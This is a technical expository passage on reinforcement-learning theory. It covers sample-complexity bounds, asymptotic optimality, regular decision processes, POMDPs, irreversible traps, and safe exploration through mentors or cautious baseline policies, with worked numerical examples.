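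The same problem makes the bound useless for most finite MDPs. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 100^1000 = 10^2000 ways to assign a next state to every state-action pair, even if all transitions are deterministic. MERL's bound is linear in the number of candidates and therefore exponential in S, while R-MAX's grows only with S²A. In the deterministic case, the first visit to each state-action pair rules out 99 per cent of the remaining candidates, so 1,000 such visits identify the environment. MERL's proof does not use the fact that one observation can count against many candidates. Lattimore and colleagues leave open whether MERL or a variant of it performs better on such classes than its bound suggests.

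The number of candidates is thus a good measure of difficulty only if learning about one reveals little about the others. Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 paper offers an alternative for environments built from separate laws, each of which predicts part of what happens next. If a machine has 20 lamps and each lamp has its own two possible laws, there are about a million possible machines but only 40 laws. For deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter prove error bounds linear in the number of laws.

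Under other assumptions, the bound grows only logarithmically with the size of the class, as in the results for value functions described earlier. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (2022) gives such a bound for agents with a limited memory, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the memory.

### No finite bound for every environment

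If the class of environments is unrestricted, there is no finite bound on the experience an agent needs to act near-optimally. For any agent that chooses between two buttons, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 for the button the agent is less likely to press, given the history, and 0 for the other. The agent's expected reward is at most 0.5 per step, although a reward of 1 is always available. At γ = 0.9, the optimal discounted return is 10, and the agent's expected return is at least 5 lower after every history.

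No finite bound on an agent's mistakes holds in every computable environment, meaning every environment a computer could simulate. The environment just described may not be computable if the agent isn't, but we can store its rewards for the first two million steps in a finite table, which is always computable, and give no reward afterwards. With ε = 1, the agent is not ε-optimal at any step until shortly before the table ends, so it makes almost two million mistakes. This rules out a bound of one million, and a longer table rules out any larger bound. Finitely many small balls therefore cannot cover the class of all computable environments.

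### What an agent can still achieve in the limit

An agent might nevertheless learn to act well eventually, after a time that depends on the environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong and a weak version of this goal. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its loss V*(h) − V^π(h) tends to zero along its own history in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of its losses up to step n tends to zero as n grows. Weak optimality allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of steps on which they occur tends to zero.

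Lattimore and Hutter prove in "Asymptotically Optimal Agents" (2011) that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. To see why, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either always gives 0, or gives 0 before step k and 1 from then on. If the second button always gives 0, each press of it loses 0.5, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing it. But if its rewards begin after that, the agent will never discover them, and its discounted future reward will stay at 5 when it could be 10.

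Weak optimality is possible here, because the agent can keep testing the second button at ever longer intervals. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that does something similar in all deterministic computable environments. It normally acts optimally for the first listed environment consistent with the history so far. At step n, with probability 1/n, it begins a burst of log n random actions. In the first million steps, it explores for about 95 steps on average. Because the bursts grow longer without limit, the policy eventually tries every finite sequence of actions.

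"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose there are two actions and only one sequence of 35 actions reveals that the agent's model is wrong. Bursts of 35 random actions begin only after about 10^15 steps, and any 35 random actions in a row have a 1 in 34 billion chance of matching the sequence. On average, one burst begins each time the total number of steps grows by a factor of 2.7, and bursts get only about one step longer over that span. The number of steps before the agent can expect to find the sequence has about 100,000 digits.

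No algorithm can run this policy either, because finding the first computable environment that agrees with the history is not computable. Lattimore and Hutter show that any weakly optimal deterministic policy must be incomputable. If such a policy were computable, a computable environment could simulate it and reward only the actions it does not take.

Whether an agent can be weakly optimal also depends on how far ahead it looks. If a reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), an agent at step t places half of the remaining weight on rewards after step 2t. A large reward might require pressing one button from step t to step 2t, and the agent would have to test this repeatedly. By the end of each test, the agent has spent half of all its steps on that test, so the share of time it spends exploring does not shrink to zero. For this discount function, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

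These impossibility results apply only to deterministic policies, as Leike (2016) emphasises in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. A randomised agent can explore with probabilities that fall to zero over time but have an infinite sum. In the example with the late reward, it could press the second button with probability 1/t at step t. Its expected loss from exploring would fall to zero, but it would almost surely keep returning to that button.

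The exploration rule has to supply randomness, because Bayesian planning alone does not explore enough. Leike describes a result by Orseau that a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments can decide that its current strategy is good enough and stop exploring. If the environment later changes, the agent may lose half of the maximum value forever.

Thompson sampling draws a candidate environment at random according to the current Bayesian weights, follows that candidate's optimal policy for an effective horizon, and draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that its expected loss tends to zero in any countable class, including classes with random environments. Thompson sampling may still make infinitely many serious mistakes, because it commits to each candidate for a whole horizon.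 *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, a strongly optimal agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Inq's loss tends to zero with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded.

Leike notes that convergence of this kind resembles a PAC guarantee. For every ε and δ, the probability that the agent is not ε-optimal eventually stays below δ. However, this convergence doesn't provide a number of steps that holds for the whole class. In the example, if the reward begins at step k, an agent that presses the second button with probability 1/t at step t has an even chance of finding it by about step 2k. The agent eventually finds the reward in every such environment, but the number of steps it loses beforehand grows in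 proportion to k.

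## Hidden states and finite memory

In many environments, only a few facts about the distant past affect what happens next. For example, a security door may open only for a robot that has asked for permission and received it. The robot has to remember whether it has permission, but it can forget everything else. Regular decision processes, which Brafman and De Giacomo introduced in 2019, are environments of this kind. Each one has an underlying finite automaton, a machine with n states that changes state as the agent interacts with the environment. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The agent cannot see the automaton, but every history leads to exactly one state, so an agent that knew the automaton's rules could always work out the current state.

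The grid described earlier, with one enemy in each column, is a regular decision process. The agent sees its own row and column and whether it has hit an enemy. The automaton has to store only the column and whether the number of hits so far is even or odd, so with ten columns it has 20 states, however long the history. An agent that knows what to remember faces an ordinary MDP of that size, and the main difficulty is finding out what to remember.

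### Learning an automaton from random episodes

An early algorithm by Abadi and Brafman groups histories by the observations that follow them, but it has to see the same history many times. If an agent crosses the grid at random, two runs coincide for 50 steps with a probability of only about 4 · 10^−20. Ronca and De Giacomo avoid this problem by building up the states one step at a time, so that each state collects the data from all the histories that lead to it. Their method works as follows:

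1. The agent generates episodes. Before each step it stops with a small probability p and starts again from the beginning. Otherwise it takes a random action.
2. An existing algorithm for learning automata processes the episodes. It extends each known state by one action, observation and reward, and compares what followed in the data with what followed the known states. If the continuations clearly differ from those of every known state, it adds a new state. Otherwise it merges the extension with the state it resembles.
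3. The frequencies in the data give the transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP whose states are those of the automaton.
4. Value iteration finds the best action in each of these states.
5. The agent returns a policy that follows the history through the learned automaton and takes the best action for the state it arrives at.

In the grid, one history might contain no hits in the first three columns and another might contain two. Each continuation is as likely after one history as after the other, so the algorithm merges them.

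The stopping probability p must be small enough for episodes to reveal the differences between states. If the agent knows there are at most n states, it sets p to 1/(10n+1), which gives an average episode length of 10n steps, or 200 in the grid. If it doesn't know a limit, it tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, repeating the whole procedure with new data each time. Rewards lost during learning do not count.

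### Seven parameters

Ronca and De Giacomo prove that the number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and seven quantities that describe the environment. The table gives the values of these seven quantities for a ten-column grid with the same enemy probabilities as before, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Quantity | Definition | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, A | Number of actions | 2 |
| Effective horizon | 1/(1−γ), here with γ = 0.9 | 10 |
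| Maximum reward | Largest reward in one step | 1 |
| Automaton states, n | Size of the smallest automaton that describes the environment | 20 |
| Reachability, ρ | Smallest non-zero probability of reaching a given state within n random actions | 0.75 |
| Distinguishability, μ | Largest difference in the probability of any one continuation under random actions, for the two states that are hardest to tell apart | 0.4 |
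| Degree of determinism, η | Smallest non-zero probability of any observation, given the history and action | 0.1 |

A random action in the grid hits an enemy with probability 1/2, so the number of hits is equally likely to be even or odd each time the agent passes a column. In 20 steps the agent passes every column twice, so it reaches a given state at least once with probability 3/4. Ronca and De Giacomo give ρ as 1/2, which counts only one pass. μ depends on the states that are hardest to tell apart, which are the even and odd states of the same column. The continuation "go up and hit an enemy" has probability 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45 in one and 0.05 in the other. Their formula gives 0.05 for μ, a cautious lower bound.

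If the agent knows n, the proof requires a number of episodes of order

(AnK/(ρη)) · ( 1/μ² + (AnK)²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) ),

where K is the number of different combinations of action, observation and reward, which is 40 here, and the maximum reward is 1. The first term in the bracket covers finding the right automaton, which takes about 130,000 episodes in the grid, without constants and logarithms. The second covers estimating its probabilities. At ε = 1 that takes about 5 · 10^16 episodes, although a learner with a simulator that knew the automaton would need only about 40,000 samples by the formula for finite MDPs. Most of the bound is therefore the result of a crude analysis, which requires every single probability to be accurate. If the agent doesn't know n, the bound rises to about 10^77 steps.

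### Why none of them can go

Ronca and De Giacomo also prove that no algorithm can have a bound that is polynomial in only some of these parameters. Simple examples show why most of them are needed. More actions make a bandit harder, and so do higher rewards or a longer horizon if ε stays the same. An agent that makes its only choice at the end of a chain of n states must walk the chain at least once. If every link of the chain fails with probability 1/2, the agent reaches the choice only once in 2^n episodes on average, so the bound must include ρ. If the choice arises only after a rare observation, the agent must wait about 1/η steps for it.

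The examples for ρ and η work only because the policy has to be near-optimal on every history, including those the agent almost never meets. The definition of ρ also assumes random exploration. In the combination lock with 20 states and 2 actions, ρ is about 3 in a million, yet R-MAX opens the lock within 230 steps. The proof shows that learning is slow if no policy can easily reach an important state, so a better measure of reachability may be possible.

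The argument for distinguishability, by contrast, rests on an unproved assumption. Suppose the agent sees 50 random bits, and someone has secretly chosen some of the 50 positions. The agent must press one of two buttons, depending on whether the number of ones in the secret positions is even or odd. It is then shown the correct answer in 90 per cent of episodes and the wrong one in the rest, and it earns a reward of 1 if its button matches the answer shown. This is the problem of learning a noisy parity function.

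An automaton with about 100 states describes this environment, because it needs to store only the current position and whether the count so far is even or odd. But two states that differ only in the count produce the same observations until the answer appears. A continuation that runs from the first bit to the answer contains 49 random bits, so its probability is below 10^−14, and μ is also below 10^−14. The other parameters stay moderate, so an algorithm whose running time was polynomial in them alone would solve noisy parity in polynomial time, which cryptographers commonly assume is impossible.

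By Hoeffding's inequality, about 500 episodes are enough to identify the secret positions with 95 per cent confidence if the agent checks all 2^50 possibilities against the data. Without noise, it could avoid this search by solving a system of linear equations. Ronca and De Giacomo count computing steps as well as actions, so their result shows that a small μ can make learning take too much computation, but not that the agent needs more experience.

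### Learning from records

Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022), in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, split learning into finding the states and solving the MDP. They showed that an agent can use standard algorithms for both parts and learn the states while already acting on them. If both algorithms have PAC guarantees, so does the combination.

Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, applied the same idea to offline learning. Their algorithm, RegORL, learns an automaton from recorded episodes, replaces each history with its automaton state, and passes the result to any offline algorithm for MDPs. Distinguishability here depends on the policy that produced the episodes. In one of their examples, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms,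 and the agent can see only the room it is in. The agent needs to remember which of four situations it is in: no cookie is waiting, or a cookie is in an unknown room, known to be in the first room, or known to be in the second.

Distinguishability, μ, can be tiny even in easy environments. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) uses a T-shaped maze in which a sign at the entrance shows whether the goal is to the north or south at the far end of a corridor. At each step in the corridor, the agent sees one of two patterns at random. If the corridor has 50 steps, any particular continuation from its start has probability at most 2^−50, or about 10^−15, and μ is no larger.

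Deb and colleagues solve this by comparing groups of continuations. Suppose the recorded policy turns north or south at random. The probability that it turns north and earns a reward is 0.5 if the sign pointed north and 0 otherwise, whatever patterns appeared in between. Their bound on the number of episodes grows with 1/μ², so raising μ from 10^−15 to 0.5 reduces the bound by a factor of more than 10^29. They found a mistake in the proof for RegORL, whose bound also grows with 1/μ² rather than 1/μ.

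The designer chooses in advance which patterns to compare, for example "this action together with this reward, at any time". The bound depends on the number of patterns only through its logarithm. In five small test environments, the simplest patterns led to policies that earned at least as much as those from two other methods. These simple patterns would hardly help with noisy parity, where the difference between two states appears only when all the remaining secret bits are taken together.

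These offline guarantees assume that μ is greater than zero under the recorded policy, but provide no way to check this. For example, a freight planner might avoid a route for one period after every late delivery on it. The records include the route and its late deliveries, but cannot show whether one delay makes another more likely in the next period. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that in such cases no amount of data changes a Bayesian's relative confidence in the two explanations. This can happen even if the policy visits every state of the automaton.

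Their algorithm, PEC, runs two candidate automata side by side. It searches all the pairs of states that the recorded policy can reach for an action of that policy on which the candidates predict different observations. If there is no such action, the records cannot distinguish the candidates. PEC can then repeat the search with other actions allowed to identify the missing experiment, which in the freight example is a single shipment on the route just after a delay. The running time is proportional to the number of pairs of states and does not depend on the length of the histories.

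Murjani and Patel found that μ was zero in three of their four test environments, and that adding the missing experiment made it positive. In a corridor where the informative action comes at the eighth step, five designed episodes provided about 50 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, as five random ones. However, PEC needs two fully specified candidates, and how to check a whole class at once remains an open problem.

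### When the history leaves doubt

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), unlike in a regular decision process, the history may not determine the hidden state exactly. The environment moves between S hidden states like an ordinary MDP, and each hidden state produces each observation with some probability. Steier gives the example of a medical system that sees symptoms and laboratory results but not the disease. The agent can calculate only a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the history. There can be infinitely many beliefs, so a finite automaton may be unable to track them.

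In the corridor of 50 doors, a wrong button immediately ends the episode. Suppose instead that every door opens whichever button the agent presses, and that the reward at the end depends on whether all 50 choices were right. Each door then has only two hidden states, "all correct so far" and "at least one mistake", but the agent can't tell them apart. Each episode therefore tests only one of the 2^50 possible codes, whereas the agent can solve the original corridor in about 100 episodes. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, use problems of this kind to prove that an algorithm may need on the order of A^(H−1) episodes, even with a small fixed number of hidden states and observations. The result holds even if the policy's value may fall 1/4 short of optimal and the algorithm may fail half the time.

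A small clue changes this. Suppose a lamp behind each door is green with probability 0.6 if all choices so far were right and 0.4 otherwise. The agent can then solve the doors in order. It tries one button at the first door 345 times, keeps it if the next lamp was green more than half the time, and otherwise chooses the other button. By Hoeffding's inequality, it makes a mistake at any one door with probability at most 0.001, so it finds the whole code in about 17,000 episodes with probability at least 95 per cent.

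Jin and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They write the observation probabilities as a matrix with one column for each hidden state, and require its smallest singular value to be at least α, for some α > 0. The larger this value, the more a difference between two beliefs must change the predicted observations. For the lamp, the columns are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the smallest singular value is 0.2. It would be zero if both hidden states gave the same observation probabilities. The condition also requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

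Under this condition, the algorithm OOM-UCB finds an ε-optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows with 1/ε² and is polynomial in S, A, H, the number of observations and 1/α. The probability of any sequence of observations is a product of matrices, one for each step. The agent estimates these matrices from how often each sequence of three consecutive observations occurs, without identifying the hidden states. It then plays the best policy for the most favourable model that fits the estimates.

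In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), Liu, Chung and colleagues extended this to environments with more hidden states than observations. A single observation cannot distinguish all the states, but the next m observations together may. They call an environment weakly revealing if those m observations do distinguish the states. Their algorithm, OMLE, keeps every model under which the data so far are nearly as likely as under the best-fitting model, and follows the optimal policy for whichever of these models allows the highest expected reward. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in S, H and A^m, among other quantities.

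Because of the factor A^m, the clue must come within a few steps. In the T-shaped maze, the goal's position doesn't affect what the agent sees until the end of the corridor, so m has to be about 50. The maze is still an easy regular decision process, because the agent saw the sign at the entrance and only has to remember it. Neither class of environments contains the other.

A designer can sometimes give the agent a way to observe the hidden state. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies agents that can choose to measure the hidden state, although measuring may do harm later. If the reward depends only on the part of the state that the agent always sees, such an environment is weakly revealing with m = 2, so a polynomial number of episodes is enough to learn a near-optimal policy.

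### Planning remains hard

Even an agent that knows all the probabilities of a POMDP may be unable to calculate a good policy. In a regular decision process, value iteration on the n automaton states finds one quickly. In a POMDP, finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Even finding the best policy that ignores the past is NP-hard. OOM-UCB and OMLE need few episodes, but they have to solve planning problems like these repeatedly, which can take an impractical amount of computation. Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient in both episodes and computation if the hidden transitions are deterministic.

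Informative observations can also make planning easier. Liu and colleagues describe a planning algorithm by Golowich and others, also from 2022, for POMDPs that satisfy a condition very similar to the one with α. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial, but the agent must already know the model.

*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) shows that, for an agent that runs forever, approximating the best long-run average reward is EXPTIME-complete even if the environment reveals the hidden state with positive probability at every step. This rules out a worst-case polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption, whereas ruling one out for a PSPACE-complete problem currently requires assuming that P ≠ PSPACE.

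## Mistakes that cannot be undone

For an agent without resets, a mistake bound measures the agent against the best it can still do from its current state. In a trap every action is equally bad, so nothing the agent does there counts as a mistake. An algorithm can therefore lower its mistake count by entering a trap on purpose.

Suppose a robot has 100 green buttons and a red one. One green button gives a reward of 1 at every press, and the others give nothing. The red button destroys the robot, which then gets no reward forever. The robot knows all this except which green button gives the reward. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a robot that tries the green buttons in turn and finds the right one last makes 98 mistakes, whereas a robot that presses the red button immediately makes one.

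Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that in some classes of environments, which they call unrealistic, the algorithm that makes the fewest mistakes heads straight for a trap. MERL does not do this, so its mistake bounds in these classes tend to be poor. The researchers call this "really a failure of the sample-complexity optimality criterion rather than MERL".

Other criteria give different results for the same trap. The table compares the two robots with a third that knows from the start which button gives a reward but presses red at step 1,001. One row uses γ-regret, which Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) study in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*. At each step, γ-regret adds (1−γ)·V*(s) minus the reward received, where s is the state the agent itself has reached.

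| | Red at step 1 | Red at step 1,001 | Tries all green buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken steps | 1 | 459 | 98 |
| Regret after 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 9,000 | 99 |
| γ-regret after 10,000 steps | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Regret after 10,000 steps, with a reset every 100 steps | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Discounted loss from the start | 100 | 0.004 | 63 |

Only ordinary regret without resets keeps growing after the robot destroys itself. γ-regret counts the loss at the fatal step but adds nothing afterwards, because even the best policy can do no better with a destroyed robot. Resets limit the damage to one episode, which is reasonable if a replacement robot is available. Discounting from the start gives an early disaster a large weight and a late one almost none, so the robot that destroys itself at step 1,001 even scores far better than the one that learns. The late disaster counts as 459 mistakes,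 the fatal step and the 458 steps before it, because the agent's policy already includes the disaster and the policy loss therefore exceeds 1 at each of those steps.

Leike raises the same objection to asymptotic optimality. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore the traps, because they might contain hidden rewards.

### Two doors

Ordinary regret would properly penalise an agent for falling into a trap, but no agent can have a useful regret guarantee that holds in every environment. Leike gives an example, originally from Hutter, in which an agent must choose between two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the doors are swapped. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

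Before the agent chooses, its data are the same in both environments, so it goes left with the same probability p in each. Its expected regret after m steps is (1−p)·m in one environment and p·m in the other. These add up to m, so in at least one environment the agent loses at least half of all possible reward in expectation. Waiting outside the doors doesn't help, because the agent also misses the reward while it waits. A mistake bound doesn't reflect this loss, because an agent that goes through a door makes at most one mistake.

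The agent therefore needs something besides trial and error. Researchers have let it ask a mentor, given it a safe policy to start from, or assumed that it can recover from every mistake.

### When the agent can always get back

For each pair of states in a finite MDP, take the policy that gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the largest of these averages. It is infinite if the agent can enter a trap and not get out.

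The optimal bias span is the most total reward an agent can lose, over a long run, by starting in one state rather than another, if it acts optimally from then on. The span is never larger than the diameter, because an agent in the worse state can travel to the better one and loses at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way.

The recycling robot has a diameter of 5, because draining a full battery takes five searches on average, while recharging takes one step. Its best policy earns an average reward of 5/6 per step in the long run. The robot earns 5/6 less in total if it starts with a low battery instead of a high one, so the span is only 5/6.

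If D is finite, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, and ε can stand for a loss per step. For a learner with a generative model, Zurek and Chen proved that the plug-in method needs order

SA·D·log(SA/δ)/ε²

samples. If the learner knows an upper limit on the span, that limit can replace D. Both rates are the best possible up to constants for a learner that fixes its queries in advance. With 100 states, 4 actions, D = 50 and ε = 0.1, the diameter formula gives 2 million samples without the logarithm. With the constants and logarithm from the theorem, it gives about 125 billion.

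Zurek and Chen's span-based method plans with a discount factor γ. A longer effective horizon brings the discounted problem closer to the average-reward one, with an error of about (1−γ) times the span. The sampling error per step is about √(span·log(SA/δ)/n) for n samples per state-action pair, and it does not depend on the horizon. The method uses the horizon that makes the two errors equal, so the learner has to know the span.

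Estimating the span from data can take arbitrarily long. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) gives an example MDP with three states, two actions and a span of 1/2, in which one policy is only slightly better than another. If the other policy were slightly better instead, the span would be huge, so the learner must determine which policy is better before it can estimate the span. The diameter is easier to estimate, and the paper's algorithm for the generative model starts by estimating it.

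A simulator also removes the danger, since nothing breaks when the learner queries a fatal action. For an agent that has to act in the environment itself, Tuynman and colleagues give an algorithm that needs on the order of SAD²/ε² steps, or 100 million in the example. They also prove that no bound polynomial in the span is possible in this setting. For example, suppose a robot falls into a pit once in a million steps, whatever it does. One of two levers in the pit lets it out immediately, and the other does nothing. The span is small because a robot that knows which lever works loses very little. But a policy that is near-optimal from every state has to choose the working lever, and the robot needs about a million steps before it can try either one.

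Regret, by contrast, can depend on the span alone. The algorithm of Zamir and colleagues has regret of order √(span·SAT) after T steps without resets, plus a term that doesn't grow with T apart from logarithmic factors. If the agent doesn't know the span, this second term is of order span²·S³A, and no algorithm can reduce it below span²·SA. For 100 states, 4 actions and a span of 10, the square-root term becomes the larger one after a burn-in of about 4 · 10^13 steps. The best earlier algorithm that was practical to compute and needed no prior knowledge had a burn-in of 10^102 steps.

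Leike extends the idea of recovery to environments that depend on the whole past. Suppose an agent behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the optimal policy. Leike calls the environment recoverable if the future value the agent loses by doing this tends to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, Thompson sampling has regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps. The condition is very strict for a fixed γ, because the time available for recovery never grows, so Leike suggests discounting that makes the agent look further ahead as time passes.

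These guarantees suit a warehouse robot that can always drive back to its charger. They don't apply if the robot can fall down a staircase and can't get back up, and it can't safely test whether there is such a staircase. They still apply if the robot has a tiny chance of escaping a trap, but D and the amount of experience needed are then enormous.

### Asking a mentor

At the two doors, a single question would be enough. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent hand over any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The agent has N candidates, each consisting of a finite MDP and a policy for the advisor. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent then does the following:

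1. It draws a candidate at random according to its current Bayesian weights and follows that candidate's optimal policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining candidate. If so, the action is safe. If not, the agent lets the advisor act.
3. It updates the weights after every step and discards candidates whose weight has become very small.

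The regret is of order (1−γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegated actions is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). For an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, this means a loss of about 1,000 out of a possible 10,000 and about ten delegated actions. But the regret bound also grows with N^(3/2), where N is the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the horizon is longer than about a million steps.

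The agent can end up performing much better than its advisor, who may act almost at random as long as every action they take is safe. The protection is only probabilistic, because the agent may discard the true candidate by bad luck and then take a fatal action that is safe under all the others.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also combines Bayesian inference with a mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, most work of this kind addresses only safety, and any reward guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from the states it has already reached. Such a guarantee has the same weakness as the mistake count, because an agent stuck in a bad state can still satisfy it.

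A finite list of candidates is unrealistic for a surgical robot that never sees the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead assume that the agent can transfer advice between similar situations. If it copies what the mentor did in a state at distance x, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L·x, for some constant L. They prove that with this assumption alone, an agent that asks for help on a share of time steps that falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The mentor's policy must also come from a class simple enough to learn when there is no danger.

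The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The agent asks the mentor for help at random times and learns to predict the mentor's actions. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for the most similar state in which the mentor, when asked, took the same action. If that state isn't similar enough, the agent asks for help.

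Suppose each state is described by one number between 0 and 1, and the agent runs for a million steps. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent asks the mentor whenever the distance exceeds 0.001. It predicts the wrong action about 32 times without noticing, and each time the probabilities of the next state are off by at most about 0.001. The chance that any of these errors matters is therefore about 3 per cent. Such an error could lose the agent all the remaining reward, so the expected regret is at most about 32,000. Regret is measured against the mentor's performance on the mentor's own path, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap.

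With n numbers per state, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) after T steps:

| Numbers describing a state | Bound for a million steps | Steps until the bound is 1% of T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10^44 |

If ten numbers describe each situation, the agent may ask for help on half of its first million steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of similarity. This amounts to reliably recognising unfamiliar situations, which is still a major open problem.

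Relying on a mentor suits work that a competent person already supervises, such as surgery or driving. But nothing protects the agent from the mentor's errors. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues learns only from the mentor's actions, not from observed rewards, so it cannot discover that an action other than the mentor's would be better.

### Starting from a safe policy

Sometimes no mentor is available, but the designer knows a cautious policy that works. In a constrained MDP, each action has a safety cost as well as a reward, and the expected cost must stay below a limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe algorithms by Liu and others (2021) and Stradi and others (2024) that satisfy such limits even though the agent doesn't know the costs in advance. Both assume that the agent observes the costs as they occur, returns to the start at regular intervals, and knows a policy whose expected cost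 is strictly below the limit.

The agent can explore if the known policy causes less damage than the limit allows. Suppose damage in an episode ranges from 0 to 10, the limit is 1 on average, and the known policy causes 0.5. The agent can then try an unknown policy in 5 per cent of episodes, because even if that policy always caused the maximum damage, the average would stay below 1. If the known policy caused exactly 1, the agent could not safely experiment at all. As the agent learns which policies cause little damage, it can use them more often.

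This approach suits tasks where damage is gradual and repairable, such as wear on a machine. It doesn't protect against a single fatal action, because a limit on expected damage still allows rare disasters. If the unknown policy were fatal and there were no resets, an agent that tried it in 5 per cent of episodes would more likely than not be destroyed within 14 episodes.

Without resets, an agent that follows a safe policy may be unable to learn anything new. An agent that knows it can safely wait outside the two doors still has no evidence about what lies behind them. It could avoid this problem if it knew exactly which actions are catastrophic, as some work assumes. Grinsztajn and others (2021) try to learn which changes are irreversible from the order in which states occur. If vases go from whole to broken but never from broken to whole, breaking one is probably permanent. Their method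 has no regret guarantee, and it can only learn this from data in which some vases break.
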